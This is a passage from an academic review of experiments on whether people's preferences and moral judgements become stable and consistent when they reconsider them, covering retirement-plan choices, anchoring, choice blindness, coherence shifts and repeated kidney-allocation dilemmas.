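Over the two sessions, intransitivities fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of those possible. Students revised nearly half of the inconsistent pairs and hardly any placebos, and they showed no sign of going back and forth within a session. They were not changing answers at random either. Many answers belonged to more than one pair, so a random change that removed one conflict would often have created another.

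The fall in intransitivity is less impressive than it looks, because when a student agreed to rank the plans, the computer rewrote their earlier choices to match the ranking, which could not contain a circle. The start of the second session is a better test, since students again chose between two plans at a time. By then, about 70% of the reduction in circles had disappeared, along with about a third of the reduction in other inconsistencies.

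Four fifths of the students had new amounts of money to consider, so they were repeating some of their old errors in fresh choices rather than strictly reverting to earlier ones. They still made fewer errors than the first time, but everyone had gone through the revision procedure, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from revising and how much from practice. Breig and Feldman let people revise choices between gambles without pointing out any conflict. By one measure, consistency rose about a quarter of the way to its maximum, even though people could revise only some of their choices.

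### Consistent, but the same preferences?

Students' final answers in the two sessions, held a few weeks apart, agreed 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their first answers and 49.2% for random ones. Among students who had the same amounts of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% for first answers to 77.7% for final ones. Benjamin and colleagues take the increase as a sign that students were approaching the same preferences in both sessions, which seems right. But even among students whose amounts of money hadn't changed, more than a fifth of final answers differed between sessions, and almost none should have if revision had brought each student to a fixed point.

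Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that treats every departure from expected utility theory as an error. The variance of the errors fell by about 70% over the two sessions, while average willingness to take risks showed no clear change. In the first section's equation, this corresponds to less noise with no clear shift in the average resting position. This interpretation depends on the model being right. The students were also willing to take risks from the start, which may have left little room for an increase.

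When students changed an inconsistent answer, they gave the reason "I made a mistake when I first chose" 45.7% of the time, and 38.4% of the time they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret the second reason as students coming to understand their own preferences better. But the questions could equally have created a new preference, and different questions might then have created a different one.

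Students became no better at following one axiom, which says that their plans for age 50 should be the same whether or not they have just turned down the safe $100,000 a year. They violated it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. (The paper's introduction mistakenly uses the name of a neighbouring axiom, whose violations fell from 12.9% to 3.8%.) Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some students may really want to violate it, perhaps because the income they turned down becomes the amount they want to beat. They calculated that this should make students bolder, but about as many students became more cautious as bolder.

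We would expect noise to produce changes in both directions, but noise doesn't explain why confrontation reduced every other kind of inconsistency and not this one. The students' reasons don't help much, because they said the two situations were different enough to justify different answers about as often under this axiom (55.9% of the conflicts they left alone) as under all the axioms together (56.8%).

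All these choices were hypothetical. The students, who were about 21, imagined an income they would live on from the age of 65, and they earned $40.25 a session whatever they chose. Benjamin and colleagues used hypothetical choices because gambles small enough for a laboratory to pay out reveal little about attitudes to large risks. But students with no money at stake lose nothing by going along with what the experimenter seems to want. The wording also hinted that their choices should agree, telling them "In one question you chose" one option, "but in another question" the other. Benjamin and colleagues now recommend "and" instead of "but". They don't know whether the revised answers would carry over to real investments, or whether inconsistency would have kept falling after the eighth round.

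### Asking first which rules people want

Nielsen and Rehbeck used real money and began by asking people whether they wanted the axioms at all. Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State students, went through three stages:

1. They looked at 18 rules, drawn with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles, and decided whether each rule should make a later choice for them. Six were axioms, six were the opposites of these axioms, and six were meaningless.
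2. They made 33 choices between gambles that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations.
3. They saw every case in which their choices broke a rule they had selected, and could revise the choices, the rule, both or neither.

The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. Only 11% of participants wanted this rule, while 83% wanted transitivity. But people who had selected an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

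In the third stage, participants faced 468 conflicts between their own choices and an axiom they wanted to follow. They changed the choices to fit the axiom, as Savage had done, in 47% of these, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. When they had selected a rule that was the opposite of an axiom, they were more likely to drop the rule (35%) than to change their choices to fit it (20%).

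It is harder to know what to make of the conflicts that people left alone. Take these two gambles:

* 10% chance of $2, 5% chance of $16, 85% chance of $19.
* 5% chance of $2, 5% chance of $3, 90% chance of $19.

The second gamble is better because it is at least as likely as the first to pay any given amount or more, and for some amounts it is more likely. But someone who compares the two line by line sees $16 against $3 and may choose the first. Participants who had asked for a rule against choosing the worse gamble broke it 194 times with choices of this kind. They left 49% of these conflicts unchanged, even after seeing the rule next to their choices. Few people can have wanted the worse gamble, so leaving a choice unchanged is weak evidence of a considered preference. Some participants probably didn't understand the explanation, and others may have been tired. They left 31% of conflicts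 unchanged at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though this difference might be chance. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, the share left unchanged rose from 33% to 65%, too large a rise to attribute to chance.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one axiom at a time, correcting for some participants and axioms supplying many more conflicts than others. They tested whether people were more likely to change their choices to fit each axiom than to fit its opposite. They found this only for transitivity and the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A from A and B.

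They tested the second of these on 451 new participants online. On average, people who had selected the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The original figures were 71% and 17%, so the effect is real but much smaller than it first appeared. Online participants may have paid less attention, since 51% selected the opposite rule.

The other four axioms showed no effect, but some had much less data than others. Participants changed their choices in 79% of their 52 conflicts with consistency, the axiom that someone who prefers A to B should prefer it every time. No axiom had a higher rate, but consistency could not pass the test because there were only seven conflicts with the opposite rule to compare it with. For the independence axiom there is plenty of evidence. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment with 500 people produced 471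 conflicts with independence and 216 with its opposite, and people changed their choices to fit the rule they had broken in 31% of each.

Bayle and colleagues give two possible explanations for this. People may reject independence, as Slovic and Tversky's results suggested, or they may find it too complicated to see that they have broken it. The revision rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but one result from the online experiment slightly favours the first. Participants who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either.

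### Circles that people keep

Transitivity is a simpler principle, and people who violate it usually want to correct themselves. Tversky's students endorsed it when he pointed out their circular choices. Circular choices that someone keeps after seeing the conflict would therefore be the most direct evidence in these experiments that reflection can leave preferences inconsistent.

Benjamin and colleagues looked for circular preferences. Before making any choices, the students read about a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Just over half could imagine feeling that way about something. Later, the 237 students who returned were shown 591 circles in their own choices and refused to rank the plans in 160 cases. In 45.6% of these refusals they said they didn't know what they preferred, and in another 28.8%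 they said the plans were equally good or too hard to rank. In 20% of the refusals, or 32 of the 591 circles, they said they felt like the game-show winner.

Fabian Herweg, Svenja Hippel, Daniel Müller and Fabio Römeis reached a very different conclusion in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They adapted Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages for 237 participants in Bonn. They called the axioms "choice assistants", left out the opposite rules, and let everyone revise their choices, including people who had declined an axiom. Participants saw all their choices relating to an axiom together.

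They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. Testing 237 people on four axioms gave 948 cases. Of these, 167 were intentional violations, 73 were mistakes, 147 were unclear, and the rest involved no violation. Intentional violations made up 70% of the 240 that could be classified.

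For transitivity, the published percentages can be turned back into counts and set beside those from Ohio:

| | Ohio | Bonn |
|---|---|---|
| Who could revise | people who had selected transitivity | everyone |
| Transitivity broken at first | 41 violations | 67 people |
| Ended up with the axiom and no circle | 27 | 11 |
| Ended up without the axiom and with a circle | 2 | 30 |
| Anything else | 12 | 26 |

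There were 27 corrections and 2 deliberate cycles in Ohio, compared with 11 corrections and 30 deliberate cycles in Bonn. Herweg and colleagues call 73% of transitivity violations intentional, but that figure is 30 out of 41 and leaves out the 26 people whose behaviour was unclear.

Much of the gap comes from who was able to revise. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had accepted an axiom at the outset, as in Ohio, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom:

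| Axiom | Everyone | Only people who first accepted it | Simpler display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never choose the worse gamble | 45.3% | 12.8% | no violations |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% | 83.3% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% | 71.4% |
| Branch independence (close to Savage's axiom) | 90.6% | 62.5% | 86.5% |

Herweg and colleagues argue that dropping people who declined an axiom hides those most likely to reject it. That is a fair objection, but including them creates a different problem. When someone produces a circle by accident and then changes nothing, the circle counts as intentional if they had declined transitivity but as unclear if they had accepted it. People may decline an axiom simply because they like to make their own choices. If they had declined transitivity because their preferences were circular, they should have produced many more circles than the people who accepted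 it, but they produced only slightly more (31% against 27%).

The most convincing cases are people who accepted transitivity, saw that their own choices formed a cycle, and then gave up the axiom rather than change their choices. Only 11 people in Bonn corrected a mistake about transitivity, so an intentional share of 43.4% implies at most about eight such people.

Regret could explain why they kept their circles. Herweg and colleagues chose gambles that regret theory predicts people will rank in a circle, such as these three, whose payments depend on the same random draw:

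| | 32% chance | 24% chance | 24% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €20 | €6 | €6 | €0 |
| B | €15 | €15 | €2 | €0 |
| C | €10 | €10 | €10 | €0 |

If we square the differences, as in the previous section, and weight them by their chances, B beats A by 19.4 to 11.8, C beats B by 15.4 to 14.0, and A beats C by 32.0 to 7.7. To feel this regret in advance, people need to see what the other gamble would have paid on the same draw. Herweg and colleagues therefore gave another 112 people a simpler display that listed each gamble's amounts and chances separately, which should have reduced the circles if visible regret caused them. Instead, the share of people who broke transitivity rose from 28% to 45%, and the share who did so intentionally rose too. The share who broke the rule against choosing the worse gamble fell from 52% to zero, so the display strongly affected those choices,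 but it doesn't explain the circles.

In Ohio, 83% of people accepted transitivity, compared with 68% in Bonn. The absurd opposite rules in Ohio may have made transitivity look better by comparison, but the language, the instructions and the name for the rules also differed, and neither experiment varied the opposite rules alone. Complexity can't account for the gap, because both experiments used the same picture to explain transitivity.

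The gambles are a more promising explanation. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's transitivity tests, one option was clearly better than the others, so a circle was probably a slip and easy to recognise as one. The Bonn gambles are much harder to rank. A, B and C pay €9.28, €8.88 and €8.00 on average, and each is better than the others on some draws. Each participant faced two such sets of three gambles, and someone who tossed a coin for all six choices would produce at least one circle 44% of the time. With the simpler display, 45% of participants did. We would expect this if many of them hardly cared which gamble they got, though it doesn't prove that they were choosing at random. People who hardly cared would have little reason to revise their choices, and Herweg and colleagues gave them no way to express indifference.

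A few people do seem to look at a circular preference and decide to keep it. The evidence for this is limited to 2 of the 41 violations in Ohio, at most about eight of the 67 people in Bonn, and 32 of the 591 circles at Cornell. The Ohio and Bonn participants came only once, though, so we don't know whether they would have given the same circle a month later.

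## How choosing and giving reasons change preferences

Choosing and reasoning make people more consistent, but they can also create new preferences. A new preference can be stable, sincere and consistent with everything else the person wants, so it qualifies as a fixed point. But if the person had seen a different number first, or considered the arguments in a different order, they might have reached a different fixed point and been just as satisfied with it. Checking for consistency can't reveal this, and neither can asking the same person again later.

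### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy something. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students priced the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The irrelevant number, or *anchor*, changed how much they offered but hardly affected which product they valued more.

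The students may not have known much about keyboards. In other experiments, people therefore priced something they had just experienced, by stating how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise again. In one of these, 90 students priced three lengths of the noise, some starting with the shortest and some with the longest:

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
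| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Both groups wanted more money for a longer noise, so neither set of prices looks unreasonable by itself. But the students who started with the shortest noise wanted about $2 more than the other group for every length. People seem to have picked a rough price for whichever noise came first and then adjusted the later prices to fit it.

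Another experiment showed path dependence more directly. Students considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order or the reverse, each for listening to a different noise. By the third noise they had all seen the same three amounts, but those who had started at 90 cents wanted 63 cents and those who had started at 10 cents wanted 45. If they had treated the amounts as information about what the noise was worth, the order shouldn't have mattered.

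Nine rounds of pricing didn't remove the anchor's effect. When students bid against each other in small auctions, the bids within each group converged, but groups with different anchors converged on different prices. The average payment for listening to a noise was 59 cents in groups that had first considered a dollar and 8 cents in those that had first considered 10 cents. This resembles the shaping that Loomes and colleagues described in repeated markets.

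It is less clear how far an anchor changes what people want, rather than the price they put on it. Students given high and low anchors ranked the noise similarly in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. But anchors also had an effect when no money was involved. People choosing between the noise and a drink of Gatorade mixed with vinegar put up with 162 seconds of noise to avoid the drink if they had first been asked about three minutes, but only 82 seconds if they had been asked about one.

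Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price, or 0.21 when the anchor was openly random. The original product experiment found correlations between 0.32 and 0.52. At 0.21, the anchor accounts for only about 4% of the variation in prices. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference.

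The effect is weak, but it can last. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) brought 150 students back four or eight weeks after they had seen a random price. At first, each extra dollar in the random price raised what students would pay by 24 cents. The effect shrank to roughly half within a week, then levelled off, and was still 14 cents after eight weeks. Most students no longer remembered the random price, and those who did were not more affected by it.

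The participants could have been trying to stay consistent with the amounts they had stated on the first day. Yoon and Fong therefore ran an online experiment in which half the participants first said only whether they would buy at the random price, and didn't state an amount until a week later. The random price affected their amounts about as much as it affected the amounts of people who stated one straight away. In the first section's equation, this looks like a temporary disturbance combined with a small lasting shift in the resting position m.

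### Liking what you chose

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm found that after people chose between two similarly attractive items, they rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Sharot and colleagues (2010) note that psychologists have replicated this result many times. According to Lee and Holyoak (2023), the common explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, in which people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something good and reduce the discomfort by lowering their opinion of it.

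For more than fifty years, few researchers noticed that the ratings would move apart even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose a woman likes a toaster slightly more than a coffee maker. Whenever she rates them, the toaster is equally likely to come out level or two points ahead, so it is one point ahead on average. The experimenter asks her to choose between these two products because she has just rated them equally, which should make the choice difficult. She chooses the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, the toaster will be one point ahead on average. Her preference hasn't changed, but the wider gap makes it look as if choosing the toaster made her like it more.

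*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) made this objection and applied it to Egan, Santos and Bloom's experiment with four-year-olds. Each child chose between two of three stickers that they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. The children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time, compared with 53% when they had not made the first choice themselves. This seems to show that rejecting a sticker made them like it less.

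If a child picks sticker A over sticker B and has even a slight preference among A, B and a third sticker, C, the possible rankings are A > B > C, A > C > B and C > A > B. C is ahead of B in two of the three. If all the rankings were equally likely to begin with, we should expect children to choose B over C only about 33% of the time, even if choosing has no effect. So the 37% is no evidence that they changed their minds.

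Comparing choosers with a control group that only rates things twice doesn't solve the problem if researchers drop the choosers who pick the item they had rated lower, because the control group still contains people who would have picked that way. Dropping them was common practice and typically excluded about a quarter of choosers.

Chen and Risen's remedy was to have everyone choose, but at different times. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some chose before the second ranking and the others after it. The two prints moved apart in the second ranking even among students who had not chosen yet, which choosing can't explain. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect, although a restricted version can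 be recovered. The error doesn't vindicate the older experiments, because the students' rankings show that the problem occurs in practice.

Researchers have since run many experiments that control for the possibility that choices only reveal existing preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 of these experiments and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Other experiments mislead people about what they chose. Johansson and colleagues (2013) secretly gave people the face they had rejected as if it were the one they had picked. These people were then more likely to pick that face later. Their original choice can't have revealed a preference for it, since they had chosen the other face.

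Choosing doesn't change every kind of preference. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk, in which simply making a choice had no detectable effect on preferences. This suggests that in the gamble experiments in the previous sections, people's earlier choices did not cause their later ones.

The evidence on how long the effect lasts is mixed. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues reported in 2012 that choosing between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings two to three years later. Taya and colleagues gave people false feedback about which faces they had chosen and found a change in preference soon afterwards, but none after a week.

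### Defending an opinion you never gave

In *choice blindness*, people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues first reported it in 2005, using a trick that replaced the face a participant had chosen with one they had rejected. Many participants went on to explain why they preferred the rejected face.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried the same thing with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In two experiments at Lund University, 372 people marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them on a tablet, which had secretly moved two to the opposite side of the scale. Some participants only read out their answers and said what the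 answers meant, while others also had to explain their reasons. Participants could correct an answer at any time, but they left about half of the altered answers uncorrected.

Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. Strandberg and colleagues' combined estimates for the altered answers give these average movements towards the false answer, in points on the scale:

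| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and only read it out | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted the false answer and gave reasons for it | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected the false answer after only reading it out | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected the false answer and gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |

After a week, people were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original opinion for 41% of the altered answers that they had accepted in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%.

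The people who accepted false answers had been less confident of their original opinions, so they may have been easier to move. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. By this measure, the false feedback moved opinions by about 12 or 13 points at first and by 5 to 7 points a week later. The lasting effect is fairly small on average, partly because people corrected half of the false answers.

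It is less clear whether giving reasons made the change larger. In the table, giving reasons appears to add about 10 points, but people who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more of the false answers, so those who still accepted one may have had especially weak opinions. Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, giving reasons made no clear difference. If people's own arguments were persuading them, those who spent longer defending a false answer might have moved further, but they didn't.

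The opinions had moved part of the way back within a week. There was no later measurement, so we can't tell whether they then settled at a new position, as the prices in Yoon and Fong's experiment did, or continued back to where they had started.

### Analysing your reasons

Giving reasons for an opinion can change it even when no one has been deceived. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Of these, 36% chose a humorous poster rather than an art print, compared with 5% of the students who had written about something else. About three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others.

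Wilson's explanation is that people write down whatever reasons are easy to put into words, then adopt the opinion those reasons support. It is easier to explain why a joke is funny than why a Monet is beautiful. Once people stop thinking about their reasons, their original taste returns (reversion, in this report's terms), but by then they have already chosen a poster to keep.

In an earlier experiment, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated with expert tasters' rankings at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for students who also analysed their reasons for liking or disliking them. The experts' rankings are a questionable standard, because a student can prefer a jam that experts dislike without making a mistake. Students' lower satisfaction with their posters is better evidence that analysing reasons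 can lead people away from what they want, because those students were judging their own choices.

The effect of giving reasons depends on the task and on how much people know about the subject. In 2000 McMackin and Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, much as Wilson and Schooler would expect, but better at estimating unknown quantities. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn had found in 1989 that people who knew a lot about a subject were less likely to change their attitudes after explaining them. Dijksterhuis and van Olden reported in 2006 that people who chose a poster after being distracted were happier with it weeks later than people who had thought carefully. However, in 2015 Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no reliable support for the broader theory that distraction improves complex decisions, either in a large replication or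 in a meta-analysis. Their work doesn't directly test the effect of writing down reasons, but it is grounds for not generalising from the poster study to careful thought in general.

### Arguments that shift towards the verdict

Even before people reach a decision, their evaluations can shift to support the option they are leaning towards. Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak call these *coherence shifts*. In a 1999 study, they asked people to judge a libel case about a message on an electronic bulletin board. The case raised issues such as free speech, the message's effects, and whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. People's opinions on these issues were largely unrelated at first. By the time they reached a verdict, they tended to think that most of the arguments supported it.

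This shift could be a sign of good reasoning, since reflective equilibrium requires a coherent set of arguments. But Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak found in 2004 that an unrelated detail could set it off. They asked people to choose between two job offers that differed in features such as salary, commute and holidays. Making one job's location more attractive led people towards that job, and they then saw its other features more favourably too, although these hadn't changed.

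Such shifts can make the outcome depend on the order in which arguments are considered, as an invented example shows. Suppose one argument for a proposal is worth 3 points and two arguments against it are worth 2 points each. If each is weighed independently, the case against wins by 1 point. Now suppose that once either side is ahead, each new argument gains a point if it favours that side and loses a point if it doesn't.

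| Order | First argument | Second argument | Third argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for comes first | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Argument for comes last | −2 | −3 | +2 | −3 |

The same three arguments now support opposite verdicts. In both cases, the person can look back and find that the arguments, as they now see them, favour the conclusion they reached. (Experiments on moral judgements, covered in the next section, test for order effects in real people.)

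Coherence shifts don't seem to last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues measured people's evaluations again and found that the shifts had largely disappeared within a week. People who accept a job while the shift lasts may later find its features no better than they did before comparing the offers.

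## How stable moral judgements are when people reconsider them

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) explain why instability matters more in ethics than in matters of taste. Nobody asks why a friend orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but if the friend says on Monday that capital punishment is immoral and on Tuesday that it isn't, we expect a reason. Reflective equilibrium also depends on some stability, because people use their judgements about cases to test their principles.

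### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). They answered again six to eight days later, and 241 answered a third time after another week. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make the stories harder to recognise.

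| Dilemma | Correlation, weeks 1 and 2 | Crossed the midpoint, weeks 1 to 2 | Crossed the midpoint, weeks 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a patient and transplant the organs | 0.61 | 8% | 6% |
| Push a man off a footbridge | 0.72 | 10% | 7% |
| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 12% | 10% |
| Lure a shark towards a lone swimmer | 0.62 | 16% | 17% |
| Cut a fellow hostage's throat | 0.66 | 16% | 15% |
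| Divert poisonous gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 20% | 16% |
| Average | 0.66 | 14% | 12% |

About one judgement in seven crossed the midpoint of the scale within a week, and those that did moved by 3.6 points on average. Just over half of the participants crossed it on at least one dilemma. The transplant case had the fewest crossings but one of the lower correlations, probably because nearly everyone rejects killing the patient, so even small changes alter how participants rank relative to one another.

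Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral views were about as unstable as answers to such dilemmas. Rehren had expected the dilemma answers to be less stable, since the dilemmas are meant to be difficult.

Most of the changes in people's answers seem to have had little to do with reasons. Almost half of the participants (46.5%) had thought about or discussed at least one of the dilemmas during the week, but only 16.2% said that this had changed their mind. Those people accounted for about 17% of all changes in ratings between the first two weeks and 19% of the midpoint crossings, so they changed their answers hardly more than anyone else did. However, people may not know why their judgements changed, as the choice blindness experiments suggest.

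Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also expected changes made for reasons to last. Instead, judgements that had crossed the midpoint once had about five times the odds of crossing it the following week as other judgements did. They conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

This conclusion seems slightly too strong. With an overall rate of 12%, those odds imply that roughly a third of the judgements that had crossed the midpoint crossed back, compared with about 9% of the rest. If the changes were only noise, each person would say yes with a fixed probability p every week, whatever they had said before. The chance of crossing between the first two weeks would be 2p(1 − p), and the chance of crossing and then crossing back would be p(1 − p), so half of all crossings would be followed by a return, whatever p is. (The true figure would be slightly lower, because some people would land on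 the midpoint.) If the changes were permanent, the people who made them would be no more likely than others to cross again. The result lies between these two predictions, so some changes probably lasted for at least another week.

### Unstable answers and close calls

Experiments that repeat the same question many times give a better idea of where the instability comes from. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In their larger study, 52 people answered at least half of the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed to hide the repetition.

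In three of these pairs, almost everyone favoured the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time or more. In the other three, which were controversial, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain 20 years and had one, but had waited longer and would be able to work more. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time in all six pairs.

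Participants did not make these departures by accident. After every choice, they saw which patient was about to get the kidney and could go back, but they did so less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain the departures either, because participants took longer over those answers. Their choices were least stable when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Someone with settled priorities and a little random noise in their answers would behave like this, because a small disturbance can change a close decision but not an easy one.

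However, Boerstler and colleagues measured stability by how often people gave their more common answer, which ignores the order of the answers. Someone who picked patient A in the first ten presentations and patient B in the last ten would score 50%, and so would someone who alternated throughout.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate lasting changes in moral preferences from random variation, because developers who train AI on people's moral preferences need to know which changes to follow. They analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions of decisions about allocating kidneys to patients. For each person and session, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the person's choices from eight features of the patients, such as years on the waiting list. If people's priorities were fixed and their choices varied only randomly,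 models from sessions far apart should agree as well as models from neighbouring sessions. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, which suggests some lasting change, but the correlation between gap and agreement was weak (−0.12) and the study covered only about two weeks.

The people who answered the repeated questions most consistently, about half of the sample, tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would be a form of convergence, or they may have been tired and taken a short cut. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot distinguish the two, and that the difference matters because an AI system should presumably follow the first kind of change and not the second.

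Repetition can also shift moral judgements in one direction. *The Moral Repetition Effect* reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, who judged wrongdoing such as sharing fake news less harshly if they had read the same description before. The paper attributes this partly to people's emotional reactions. Unlike random noise, such a shift doesn't average out over many rounds, so researchers who ask people to reconsider a wrong several times may make them more lenient without giving them any reason to be.

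### Reconsidering cases that should match

People sometimes judge two cases differently even though the cases do not seem to differ in any way that matters morally. Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi studied what people do about this in *Fallible but improvable*, presented at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. In their main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time.

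Everyone then judged the cases again, after the researchers had randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw the cases one at a time, as before. Another saw each pair together on one screen. The third looked at their own earlier answers and said whether these were consistent before seeing each pair together. The percentages below are of the pairs that were inconsistent at first.

| | Everyone | One at a time | Together | Together, after the prompt |
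|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became less inconsistent | 63% | 56% | 68% | 66% |
| Became fully consistent (included above) | 46% | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Stayed the same | 30% | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Became more inconsistent | 7% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Average inconsistency score at first | 5.16 | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average inconsistency score afterwards | 3.16 | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |

The inconsistency score is the sum of the differences between the two ratings in each of a person's five pairs, so it runs from 0 to 25. Many of the inconsistencies were small. The first-round scores imply that the ratings in an inconsistent pair differed by about 1.7 points on average.

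The 63% figure overstates the effect of reconsidering, for much the same reason that early studies overstated the effect of choosing. If people's ratings vary at random, two ratings that were far apart by chance in the first round will tend to be closer in the second, even if nobody is trying to be consistent. Some pairs that matched by chance in the first round will differ in the second, but the percentages leave those out. The inconsistency score includes every pair, so random variation alone should not have changed its average. The average fell by almost two fifths, which is good evidence that people became more consistent.

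Seeing the cases together reduced people's inconsistency scores by 38% on average, compared with 23% for those who saw the cases one at a time. The prompt brought the reduction to 48%, but the extra improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.069). People who admitted that their answers were inconsistent reduced the inconsistency more, although some of them changed nothing, and some people who didn't admit it also became more consistent.

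The prompt may have added little because people are not very good at judging their own consistency. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) found in two large British samples that people were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in someone else's moral judgements than in their own. The researchers see this as a reason to ask other people to examine our moral views, according to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025).

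People's judgements became more consistent in the experiment, but two rounds are too few to show whether they would stop changing. The average inconsistency score fell from 5.16 to 3.16. If each further round removed the same share of the remaining inconsistency, the score would fall to 1.94, then 1.19, and eventually approach zero. If people had already made all the corrections they wanted to, it would stay at 3.16. It could also rise again, as it did among the students who revised their choices between retirement plans and came back weeks later. The data fit all three possibilities equally well, because both rounds took place within one short online experiment.

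Some of the remaining inconsistencies may not be mistakes. The researchers decided which cases were morally equivalent, and a participant who sees a relevant difference between them has no reason to rate them the same. Even an inconsistency score of zero would not show that someone had stopped revising, since they could keep changing both ratings in a pair by the same amount.

Becoming consistent doesn't necessarily bring people's judgements closer together either. Someone who rates one case 2 and its equivalent 5 can settle on 2 for both, while another person with the same ratings settles on 5. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people’s fairness judgments*, uses a simple model to predict that thinking about what is right can make people differ more. For example, two people may both keep most of a sum of money for themselves when they don't give it much thought, even though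 one believes in equal shares and the other in making the total as large as possible. If reflection makes both of them act on their ideals, they become less selfish, but their choices differ more than before.

### When a principle meets a contrary case

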